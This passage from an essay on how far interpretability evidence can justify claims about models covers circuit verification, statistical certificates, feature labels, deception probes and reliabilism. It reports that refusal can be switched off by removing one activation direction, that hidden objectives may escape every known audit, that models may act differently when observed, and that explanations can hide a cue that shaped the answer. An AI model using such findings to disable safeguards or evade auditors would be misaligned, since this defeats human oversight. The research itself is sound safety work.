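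Circuits found by sampling met this condition in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the image dataset. When the verifier had to approve every removal of a component, all the circuits met it and were only slightly larger. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they averaged 19 components instead of 16. But each of these circuits took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling. The networks were standard image classifiers from the verification literature, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

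### What a finite experiment can settle

Nobody can test a language model on every prompt, so claims about how one works usually rest on a finite number of trials. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when a finite number is enough. Write $\theta$ for the true mechanism and $H$ for the set of mechanisms that would make the claim false. An experimenter can choose among several actions, such as altering one component and recording the output. $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the outcomes of action $a$ under mechanism $\theta$, and $w_a$ is the fraction of trials that the experimenter spends on that action. The *information distance* is

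$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \inf_{\theta' \in \overline{H}} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}),$$

where $\overline{H}$ is $H$ together with its boundary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how strongly an average trial favours the true mechanism over a rival $\theta'$. So $D^*$ is the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter chooses the best mix of actions.

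Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable probability of asserting the claim if it is false. He and colleagues proved that any test that is certain to confirm the true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. Roughly speaking, each trial adds $D^*$ to the logarithm of the odds against the hardest rival, and the experimenter has to reach odds of $1/\alpha$ to 1. If $\alpha = 0.05$, the odds are 20 to 1, and $\ln 20$ is about 3. If $D^* = 0.01$, the experimenter therefore needs about 300 trials.

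If researchers claim that a set of components succeeds more than 90% of the time and the true figure is 94%, the distance is about 0.01. In a small recurrent network with this gap, certifying the claim took a median of 1,280 trials, compared with a theoretical minimum of 293. With a gap of two percentage points instead of four, the median rose to 5,810 and the minimum to about 1,260, because the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

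When $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can settle the claim, because mechanisms that would make it false can produce the same data as the true mechanism, or data arbitrarily close to it. A test that confirms the claim at most 5% of the time under those mechanisms will also confirm it at most 5% of the time under the true one, however many trials the experimenter runs.

He and colleagues compared two four-unit networks, one whose units feed back into one another and one that passes signals along a chain. Two steps after the input, both networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities from every starting state. For any claim that is true of one network and false of the other, $D^*$ is therefore zero if the experimenter sees only the input and that output. If the experimenter also records one interior unit, about 17 trials are enough to reach expected odds of 20 to 1. The example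 makes the usual argument for looking inside models precise, and it applies even when nobody has trained the model to deceive.

### Auditing seven language models

He and colleagues then tested claims about seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families. The tasks were the "Mary and John" problem, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. Each trial took two prompts with different answers and used activation patching to copy the outputs of some attention heads at the last token from one prompt to the other. The trial succeeded if the model then preferred the answer to the prompt the outputs came from.

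Before the audit, He and colleagues searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. They then registered claims of the form "at most three heads suffice", meaning that some set of that size succeeds more often than a threshold such as 90%, along with a predicted range for the number of trials. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each. The number of trials fell within the registered range for 89% of the certified claims, although they had designed the range to contain only 80%. Registration stops researchers from choosing their claims after seeing the results. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud set thresholds in advance for claims about small recurrent networks, and 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed.

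More commonly, researchers estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the estimate clears the threshold. In six GPT-2 models, when the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure wrongly accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The certificate accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 audits.

Models with nearly the same accuracy often used different circuits. Three Qwen models recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest sufficient set of heads had exactly two in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion. On the "Mary and John" task, GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two each. When He and colleagues followed one of those five through the second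 half of its training with a 95% threshold, the number of heads needed went from two to three and back, while accuracy stayed above 97%. A certificate for an early snapshot may therefore not hold for the finished model.

### What the guarantees take for granted

Proofs and certificates are arguments from premises. Someone who accepts a conclusion because of such an argument has inferred it, so it is not a basic belief for them. How much this matters depends on how hard the premises are to defend.

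Trust in these findings depends partly on the formal statement meaning what people take it to mean. Kevin Wang and colleagues' circuit for GPT-2 small has 26 heads, including head 9.9, the "name mover". The smallest sufficient set that He and colleagues found for the same model and task has three heads and doesn't include 9.9. The results can both be right, because Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that take part in the task, while He and colleagues looked for the fewest heads that can carry a different answer into the model.

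Even "minimal" is ambiguous, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses of it. In their toy example, a circuit's three components carry the signals $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and equal signals cancel out. The circuit is minimal in one sense because removing any one component changes the output, but it isn't minimal in a stricter sense because removing both copies of $x_1$ changes nothing.

Software cannot do all of the checking. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) proves theorems about one-layer transformers, and the core program of the proof assistant Lean checked every proof. A human expert still had to check that each formal statement matched the meaning, assumptions and scope of the ordinary-language claim.

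The guarantees also depend on which inputs people use. Gross and colleagues calculated their bounds for four random numbers. The copying step did not reliably favour the right number when that number was below about seven. All four numbers are that small in only about one random input in 7,000, but someone who used the model mainly for small numbers might find its accuracy far below the bound. He and colleagues built their GPT-2 prompts from 12 templates and 149 names, and a success rate on those prompts may not hold for a legal contract that mentions two people called John.

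Researchers must also decide what counts as a component. This choice matters little for the claim that some set of three heads suffices, since finding one such set proves it, but it matters more for the claim that no smaller set does. He and colleagues considered only attention heads, copied whole at the last token, so a smaller mechanism made of other parts could exist without contradicting their result. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) defines an interpretation as valid only relative to a way of dividing the network into parts, a distribution of inputs and an error rate.

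To trust a proof, we also need the verifier to be free of relevant bugs and the computer to have run it correctly. Computers round numbers, so a theorem about exact arithmetic needs a further argument before it applies to a real program. Gross and colleagues supply such an argument. The proof must also cover the same weights the developer deploys.

Certificates need one more premise, about how likely the claims were to be true before testing, because $\alpha$ is not the probability that a certified claim is false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which only 10 are true. With $\alpha = 0.05$, they might certify all 10 along with about 50 false ones, so a certified claim would have only about a one in six chance of being true. The experiment by He and colleagues was in a much better position, since their pilot had already favoured the claims and every certified set cleared its threshold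 again on fresh prompts. The 5% guarantee does not include this additional evidence.

### The dispute over computer-checked proof

Philosophers have argued over the premises about software and hardware since 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. The proof involved more than a thousand cases, and a computer did calculations that nobody could check by hand in a lifetime.

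Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed the nature of mathematical knowledge. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. A traditional proof is convincing, can take a formal shape, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can check it.
2. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because a computer did an essential part of it.
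3. Confidence in the computer's part rests on empirical facts about machines.
4. So mathematicians know the theorem partly by experiment, and it is open to the kinds of error that experiments are.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A proof that is hard to check may contain a mistake, but it is not a new kind of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that computer calculation has an empirical side but denied that this was new, because the same is true of calculation by people. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known only through experience, but pointed out that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a mathematician's.

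In 1998 Tyler Burge argued against the third premise. Anyone who works through a long proof relies on memory for the earlier steps, and does not first need evidence that their memory is reliable. Burge calls this support *entitlement*. *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that entitlement, unlike justification in his narrower sense, does not require people to be able to cite reasons. Burge argued that mathematicians can be entitled to rely on a computer in the same way. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey agree in the case of Appel and Haken, who understood the reasoning their program automated. Duede and Davey do not extend this to neural networks, whose workings are opaque. But they think a proof checker that automates human checking can supply the same kind of knowledge, even if an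 opaque model wrote the proof.

If Burge is right, researchers who understand the calculation in a compact proof do not need separate evidence that their computer works, as long as they have no reason to suspect a fault. They still need the other premises, and they still infer the conclusion, just as a mathematician infers a theorem from axioms even if no experience is involved. The claim that any network with certain weights answers at least 95% of a given set of inputs correctly may be pure mathematics, but a developer also needs to know that the model on their servers has those weights, which is an ordinary empirical claim.

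Burge's argument helps even less with certificates. It may cover the theorem about $D^*$ and the arithmetic, but the conclusion generalises from a random sample of prompts, so it is an inference from experience on any account.

If Tymoczko is right, people need positive reasons to rely on the computer, but these are often easy to get. Appel suggested that worried readers could write their own program to check his calculations, and researchers can do the same for a compact proof. Reliance on a verifier is harder to defend on either view. Appel and Haken knew what their program did with each case, but many people who use a verifier have not studied its code. They are more like the readers who trusted the 96% detection rate before Cooney and colleagues found the discrepancy in the threshold code.

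Proofs and certificates give modest foundationalists unusually good inferences about a model, with explicit premises that different people can check separately. Classical foundationalists gain much less, because several of those premises are fallible beliefs about files, machines and samples. Neither group gains new basic beliefs about the model.

### From a circuit to a safety claim

Compact proofs can in principle cover more than accuracy, because the score $f$ could measure any aspect of behaviour that researchers can define formally. But honesty has no agreed definition that a program could apply to everything a language model writes. A formal substitute, such as "never outputs a sentence from this list", would be easier to prove but would give people much less reason to trust the model.

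An average can also hide rare failures. A 95.3% guarantee allows the model to be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Even a 99.99% guarantee would allow a hidden fault that appears on one input in a million, and an attacker who knew about the fault could trigger it every time.

He and colleagues came closest to a safety claim when they studied refusal. In five models, they certified that removing a single direction from the activations leaves more than 90% of harmful requests unrefused. The certification took 120 to 200 trials per model. On a test set of 572 harmful requests, removing the direction reduced the models' refusal rates from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction made the same models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

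These findings about a safety mechanism are secure, but if anything they are a reason to trust the mechanism less, because anyone who can edit the model's activations can switch it off. The researchers also counted a response as a refusal if a refusal phrase appeared in its first 12 tokens, so a model that apologised and then gave the dangerous instructions would have counted as refusing.

Safety claims also tend to be harder to prove because of their logical form. One example is enough to prove that some set of three heads suffices, but proving that a model has no hidden objective requires ruling out every possible one. He and colleagues did certify claims of this second form about circuits. They needed between about 110,000 and 330,000 trials to show that no pair of heads in a model was sufficient. They could list all the pairs, but nobody can list all the forms that a hidden objective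 might take, so nobody can work out $D^*$ for the claim that there is none. If a model with a hidden objective could produce the same results as an honest one in every experiment that the auditors know how to run, $D^*$ would be zero, and more trials would not help without a new kind of measurement.

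## Whether naming a feature already depends on other beliefs

Proofs and certificates add no basic beliefs about a model, so a foundationalist's only remaining candidates are the readings themselves and the labels that researchers give them. Wilfrid Sellars and Laurence BonJour offered general arguments that, if correct, rule out every basic belief that comes from experience, including a researcher's belief about what number is on the screen.

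### Sellars's dilemma

Someone looks at a screen, and the looking is supposed to justify a belief about what is there. The dilemma asks how it could. In the version that BonJour developed from Sellars's work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a belief from experience is basic, what justifies it is a direct awareness of something, such as a pain or a patch of colour.
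2. This awareness either classifies its object (as a pain, as red) or does not.
3. If it does, it can support a belief, but a classification can be mistaken, so it needs justification too.
4. If it does not, it needs no justification, but it can't provide any, because it gives no reason to believe one thing rather than another.
5. So direct awareness cannot justify a belief without further support.

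A raw activation vector fits the fourth premise. It is neither true nor false, and on its own it gives no more reason to think the model is lying than to think it is counting. The label "this direction represents deception" fits the third premise. It could support a safety claim, but a person is justified in believing it only if they know what the researchers counted as deception and how else the honest and deceptive examples differed.

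Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word "feature" for two things. One is the *vehicle*, a component inside the model, such as a direction, that readings are about. The other is the vehicle's *content*, the thing it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which is what labels describe. Philosophers disagree about whether a vehicle gets its content from the inputs that activate it, the outputs it causes, the training examples or its relations to other vehicles. Anyone who labels a feature relies on some answer to that question.

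The concepts researchers start with also affect what they find. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) mentions work on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes that sort squares into "black" and "white" give very different results from probes that sort them into "mine" and "yours".

Foundationalists have two main replies to the dilemma. One, from Fumerton, is that no single act of awareness has to justify a belief by itself. A person who is directly aware of a pain, of the thought "I am in pain" and of the fit between them has all the justification they could want, though none of the three is enough alone. This may be right about pain, but it does not help with a model. The reply requires direct awareness of the fact itself, and a researcher studying a model is at most directly aware of how a screen looks.

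Pryor and Michael Huemer can reject the third premise instead. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have measured them. Those people aren't unreasonable, because how things look is not a judgment anyone has to defend. The appearance still has content, since it presents one line as longer. So a state can give someone a reason for a belief without needing a reason itself. This reply seems good enough to restore the belief that the screen shows 0.93. Whether it also works for labels depends on whether a model's contents can ever look a certain way to someone, as the lines do.

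### BonJour's demand for a reason

BonJour, who was developing a coherence theory at the time, had a second argument. It starts from the premise that people are justified in a belief only if they have some reason, from their own point of view, to think it is likely to be true.

1. Suppose that a belief is basic because it has some feature X, such as coming from perception.
2. X justifies the believer only if they have reason to think that the belief has X and that beliefs with X are likely to be true.
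3. Those reasons are further justified beliefs, which the believer has to infer from something else.
4. So the original belief depends on others and is not basic.

Suppose a researcher reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly, sees that they share an obvious theme, and labels the feature with it. Reading the texts is enough to check that they share the theme. But to trust the label, the researcher also needs to believe that labels chosen this way are usually right, and reading those ten texts can't show that.

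Foundationalists have a strong answer to the argument as a piece of general philosophy. If X is "fits with the rest of what the person believes", the argument counts equally against coherentism, because people would first need reason to think that their beliefs fit together and that beliefs that do so are likely to be true. An argument that leaves nobody justified in believing anything probably sets too high a standard for justification, and the natural premise to drop is the second. Michael Bergmann objects that without this premise, people can have justified beliefs but no assurance, from their own perspective, that those beliefs are true. That lack of assurance matters to a developer who has to answer to regulators.

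Researchers can also test whether labels with a given X are usually right.

### Convincing labels that were wrong

An early test concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's classification. If a network classifies a photograph as a junco and the map highlights the bird, people naturally conclude that the network relied on the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, until no learned weights remained. Maps from two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

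A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each image, and the map would have looked plausible to a person.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicates this result by showing that Guided Backpropagation can pass the randomisation test. Its experiments used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. On these images, Guided Backpropagation's maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained network and looked different for a random one. The test's outcome therefore depends on the images, so anyone who cites the original test against a saliency map also relies on the belief that its images were suitable.

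Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a similar surprise in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the model's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear label and seen no evidence against it.

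To find out how common this was, the researchers examined 25 randomly chosen neurons using four collections of text. Annotators looked at ten sentences at a time, without knowing whether these were top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random selections, so they were not imagining the patterns. But the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the collections. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of activation space. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another within a collection and differ between collections.

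Much of this work now uses features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, and language models write many of the labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this procedure could distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made random versions of each size, some by drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They then trained sparse autoencoders on all the versions and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in further examples activated it. The feature's score measured how accurate these judgments were.

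The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest ones. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each occurrence of a word, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

The likely reason is that a random network still has some order in it. A given word enters it in the same form each time, so a feature can respond to that word even though the network has learned nothing. Features in the random networks did tend to respond to one or a few words, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. So "active on the word *dog*" could accurately describe a feature in a random network, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training had put a concept of dogs there. Heap and colleagues do not deny that sparse autoencoders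 find learned features in trained models. They argue that a high average score is not enough to show it, and that researchers should routinely compare their results with a randomised model.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) still uses this score. Its sparse model, in which only a few neurons can be active at once, scored 0.866, compared with 0.565 for an ordinary dense model and 0.5 for guessing. The sparse model also scored higher than a dense model of the same width, which reached 0.667. This is good evidence that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe. To show that the descriptions name something the network has learned, researchers would also need the score of an untrained sparse model.

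### Information that the model may not use

Even when a model's activations contain the information that a label names, the model may not use it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied this with multiple-choice questions. A sentence before each question said that an expert had chosen a particular answer, which was always wrong. In three models, this cue made the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. The models were also asked to explain their answers, and in three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the cue still influenced the computation that produced the explanation.

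In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that predicted, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is perfect), which answer the cue had named. Changing the activations along this direction had a large effect on the model's output, and in all three runs the effect was larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry. Many researchers would have concluded from these results, without further tests, that the explanation depends on the cue.

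Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure, but with the cue labels scrambled, so that it could not carry information about which answer the expert had named. The part of the effect that is specific to the cue is

$$\Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0),$$

where $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the intervention along the original direction and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect along the scrambled one. The scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it had nothing to do with what the cue said. Eftekharizadeh judged that the remainder did not establish that the explanation used the cue.

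It also doesn't show that the model ignores the cue, since the model could use it by some route that these interventions missed. In a fourth model, one measurement passed its control, but the interventions being compared differed in size, which might explain the result. Researchers typically use interventions to address the weakness of probes, but here the conclusion from an intervention depended on a belief about which control was right.

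### How far the wording outruns the method

A single verb can introduce much of this extra dependence. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it distinguishes three levels of question. The lowest is whether two things go together, the next is whether changing one changes the other, and the highest is whether the outcome in a particular case would have been different if something else had been different. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

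A pilot study compared the level of the wording with the level of the method for 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% had wording above the method. The gap was one level for 41.1% of claims, typically because researchers had used activation patching and then written about "the circuit", which implies there is only one. It was two levels for 12.4%, for example when researchers took a probe's success to show that the model "encodes" something.

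These figures are rough. A Claude model did the main coding, and when other language models repeated it with the same instructions, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". More lenient rules about conventional phrases lowered the main figure to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues say the study is about vocabulary and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

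Their coding rules put "encodes" at the highest level, but their checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim at the lowest. A regulator who reads that a direction "encodes deception" therefore can't tell from the sentence how much else has to be true for the claim to hold.

### Ascribing beliefs and lies to a model

Calling something a "deception feature", in the full sense of the word, assumes that the model has something like intentions. Williams and colleagues report the standard philosophical view that to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. A less demanding definition, such as "output that predictably misleads users", avoids this assumption, but people could then identify deception from the outputs and their effects, without looking inside the model.

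What would justify ascribing a belief to a model? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for an internal representation:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites, and gives the same result when someone rephrases a sentence.
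- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model's output depends on it in the way that actions depend on beliefs.

A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees, and no standard is enough alone. Researchers had selected one probe for its accuracy, which fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probe on facts that included negations. Coherence alone is too weak because many properties other than truth, such as being believed by most Westerners, are just as coherent.

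A researcher cannot show from a single reading that a representation meets these standards, because coherence and uniformity are relations among many readings, and use is a relation between readings and outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite Donald Davidson's view that a supposed belief that fits with no others would not be a belief. On that view, a researcher who ascribes one belief to a model has to ascribe many.

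Friedman and Duede go further and argue that researchers need evidence from behaviour in a variety of situations. Their argument turns on the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. An engineer who designs a footbridge may assume that a crowd will fill it every day, without believing this for a moment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

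1. To be justified in saying that a model believes something, researchers must be able to rule out that it merely accepts it.
2. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while what someone accepts varies with the practical stakes.
3. A probe that separates true statements from false ones could succeed in either case.
4. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.
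5. So findings about a model's internals do not justify ascribing a belief without evidence from behaviour.

A comparison from Joshi and colleagues helps with the third premise. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and people can tell them apart only by bringing a magnet close.

Herrmann and Levinstein give reasons to resist the conclusion. Philosophers usually work out people's beliefs from their choices, for example by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not want them. Researchers can inspect and change any number inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that it makes more sense to look there. Their objection to relying on choices has weakened since 2024, because models now use tools, write and run code and send email, which gives researchers much more behaviour to observe.

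A better objection challenges the fourth premise. Researchers could vary the stakes in the prompt and track the probe's score instead of the output. If the score for "the crowd will fill the bridge" rose when the prompt asked for a safe design and fell when it asked for a forecast, that would suggest acceptance. But this test works only if the probe tracks a state that guides what the model does, and researchers can find that out only by examining outputs. Behavioural evidence is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient, since Friedman and Duede allow that a model might act differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

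### Needing support and being open to defeat

Modest foundationalists can accept the results of all these experiments and deny that they show what Sellars and BonJour argued. Pryor holds that justification can be both immediate and open to defeat. Suppose a wall looks red to someone, and she therefore believes it is red. If she learns that red lamps are shining on it, she loses her justification, but it does not follow that her justification had depended on a justified belief about the lamps.

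On this view, the experiments supply defeaters. Someone who trusted high description scores before 2025 may have been justified at the time, but after reading Heap and colleagues, they have a reason to doubt the scores until they see a comparison with a randomised model. The view also explains why saliency maps still look convincing to people who know the work of Adebayo and colleagues. Like the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, the maps look the same as before, but their appearance is no longer a good reason to trust them.

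The alternative to Pryor's view is also unattractive. If people had to rule out every defeater in advance, a researcher would need to exclude random networks, unrepresentative texts, faulty code and problems that nobody has thought of yet. Each check would rest on further beliefs with possible defeaters of their own, so the researcher could never finish.

To find out whether a belief needs support from background beliefs, we should imagine removing them, rather than replacing them with contrary ones. A child who has no beliefs about lighting can still be justified in believing that a wall is red. Someone might see the score 0.93 beside the word "deception" without knowing which texts the researchers used or what they counted as deception, and without any opinion about whether scrambled labels would have produced the same score. Nothing has defeated their belief that the model is being deceptive,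 but they have no justification for it. They could take the word of whoever chose the label, but then they would be relying on that person having good grounds.

### Which labels the replies save

Some labels come close to passing this test. People who read the top Quora sentences for neuron 221 can tell that they are about the meaning of songs, and nothing that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in Wikipedia or in novels counts against that. The belief that these are the top sentences depends on the software, as does the full claim about a printed score. The belief that the top Quora sentences are about songs is therefore about as close to basic as the belief about the score, but it is only about those sentences, and we learn very little about BERT from it.

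"This neuron responds to questions about songs" is more informative, but it covers sentences that the researchers never tried. They would need reason to think the Quora questions were representative to be justified in believing it, and those questions were not representative. A label restricted to Quora questions would have been safer, as would "active on the word *dog*" for a feature that researchers had tested on a large sample of ordinary text. Both of these narrower labels are modest inferences from samples, and researchers often have good grounds for such inferences.

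Pryor's reply does not apply to the labels that matter most for safety. Experience can present a wall as red, but it does not present a model as using a piece of information, still less as intending to mislead someone. Researchers need to know what happens under a suitable control before they can justify a label about use. To ascribe a belief or a lie, they also need evidence about how the model behaves when circumstances change. Without these background beliefs, the label has no justification that an experiment could defeat.

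Foundationalists can accept this result, because their view never required labels to be basic. A label can rest on many other beliefs and still trace back, along the branches of Alston's tree, to what people saw on a screen. One of those branches has to support the belief that this method usually gives the right label. BonJour asked for much the same thing, and foundationalists who accept the principle of inferential justification can't dismiss his request as excessive, because they require such a belief for every inference. The obvious way to support that belief is to test the method on models whose contents researchers already know, such as models with a planted fault, and count how often it is right.

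## Whether a method's track record can justify its readings

According to *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show this. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) counts it among the leading theories of justification. If reliabilism is correct, some labels could be basic after all, because a reliable method would be enough to justify them, and researchers wouldn't need a further belief that the method is reliable.

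### How a label could be basic

Alvin Goldman set out the theory in a 1979 paper that several epistemologists later saw as a turning point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. On Goldman's view, good eyesight produces justified beliefs and wishful thinking does not, because eyesight is usually accurate. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing it is there, even if she has never wondered how well her eyes work. David Armstrong had already compared such beliefs to the readings of a good thermometer, which match the temperature because laws of nature connect the two.

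Goldman distinguished inference, which takes other beliefs as inputs, from processes such as perception, which don't have to. If a reliable process takes no beliefs as inputs, the beliefs it produces are basic.

Suppose an engineer has watched a deception probe for months. When its warning light comes on, she immediately believes that the model's last answer was a lie, without reasoning from any premise about the probe. If the whole process that leads from the model's activations to her belief usually produces true beliefs, a reliabilist can call her belief basic. Chudnoff held that an expert's snap judgement gets part of its justification from past cases. A reliabilist can answer that the past cases only explain how the expert became reliable.

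To apply the theory, though, someone has to decide which process to assess, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. The engineer's process could be described as reading a probe, or more narrowly as reading an early-layer probe on a sentence about cities. The early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on plain statements but ranked negated ones backwards. The process behind her belief could therefore be reliable under one description and unreliable under another, and reliabilists have not agreed on a rule for choosing the description.

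### Reliability in systems that nobody can survey

*Computational reliabilism* applies the theory to opaque computer systems. *Grounds for trust* (2019) developed it for simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends it to machine learning. On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that most of its outputs are true. Its makers and users must also have specified, coded and maintained it using *reliability indicators*, which include measures of technical performance, sound scientific practice, and a community of experts able to accept or reject results. A microscope, for example, is reliable partly because the laws of optics guided its construction and partly because its users know what they are looking at.

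Durán presents computational reliabilism as an alternative to looking inside an algorithm. But many interpretability tools are opaque too. A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to write a description of an activation and another that is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. Nobody can follow every step in either model, so computational reliabilism may be the best available account of what could justify the tool's descriptions.

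A method can score highly without being reliable in Durán's sense. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and it was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on random labels, it was right 48% of the time, which suggests that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán argues that these results still did not justify believing that a person was a criminal, because developers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

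*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) treats computational reliabilism as a theory about frequencies of success. In the 2025 chapter, however, Durán prefers to describe reliability as a propensity to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. Safety claims need this kind of reliability, which past successes alone cannot establish.

### A probe that confirms itself

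In 2000, Jonathan Vogel described a driver who trusts her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. Vogel argued that reliabilism would let her establish the gauge's accuracy just by looking at it repeatedly. Suppose that an untested lie probe is in fact right 95% of the time. An engineer could reason as follows:

1. The probe scores an answer as honest. Since the probe is reliable, she is justified in believing that the answer is honest.
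2. She can see the score, so she is also justified in believing that the probe scored the answer as honest.
3. She concludes that the probe was right about this answer.
4. She does the same for 1,000 answers and finds that the probe was right every time.
5. She infers that the probe is extremely accurate.

The probe was wrong about roughly 50 of those answers, and she had no way to notice. Each step looks acceptable to a reliabilist, yet she has not tested anything. Stewart Cohen named this the problem of *easy knowledge* in 2002. He argued that it affects every theory that lets a source justify beliefs before people have justification for thinking the source reliable. Pryor's account of perception is one such theory, so modest foundationalists can't avoid the problem by rejecting reliabilism.

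One response is to reject step 1 and require independent support for the probe's reliability first. That requirement is sensible for probes, but applying it to every source brings back BonJour's demand and the regress. Other philosophers, including Peter Markie, accept that such reasoning can justify a belief and say its only fault is that it fails to persuade anyone who already doubts the source. That view seems too permissive, because it would give the engineer a reason to become more confident in a probe that nobody had ever checked.

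A better response is to reject step 5. Michael Titelbaum calls investigations like this one "no-lose", because they cannot come out against the hypothesis. If $A$ is perfect agreement between the probe and the engineer's beliefs, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{probe accurate})}{P(A \mid \text{probe useless})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1,$$

so observing $A$ leaves the odds where they were. A reliabilist can add that self-checking is an unreliable process, since it certifies good and bad probes alike.

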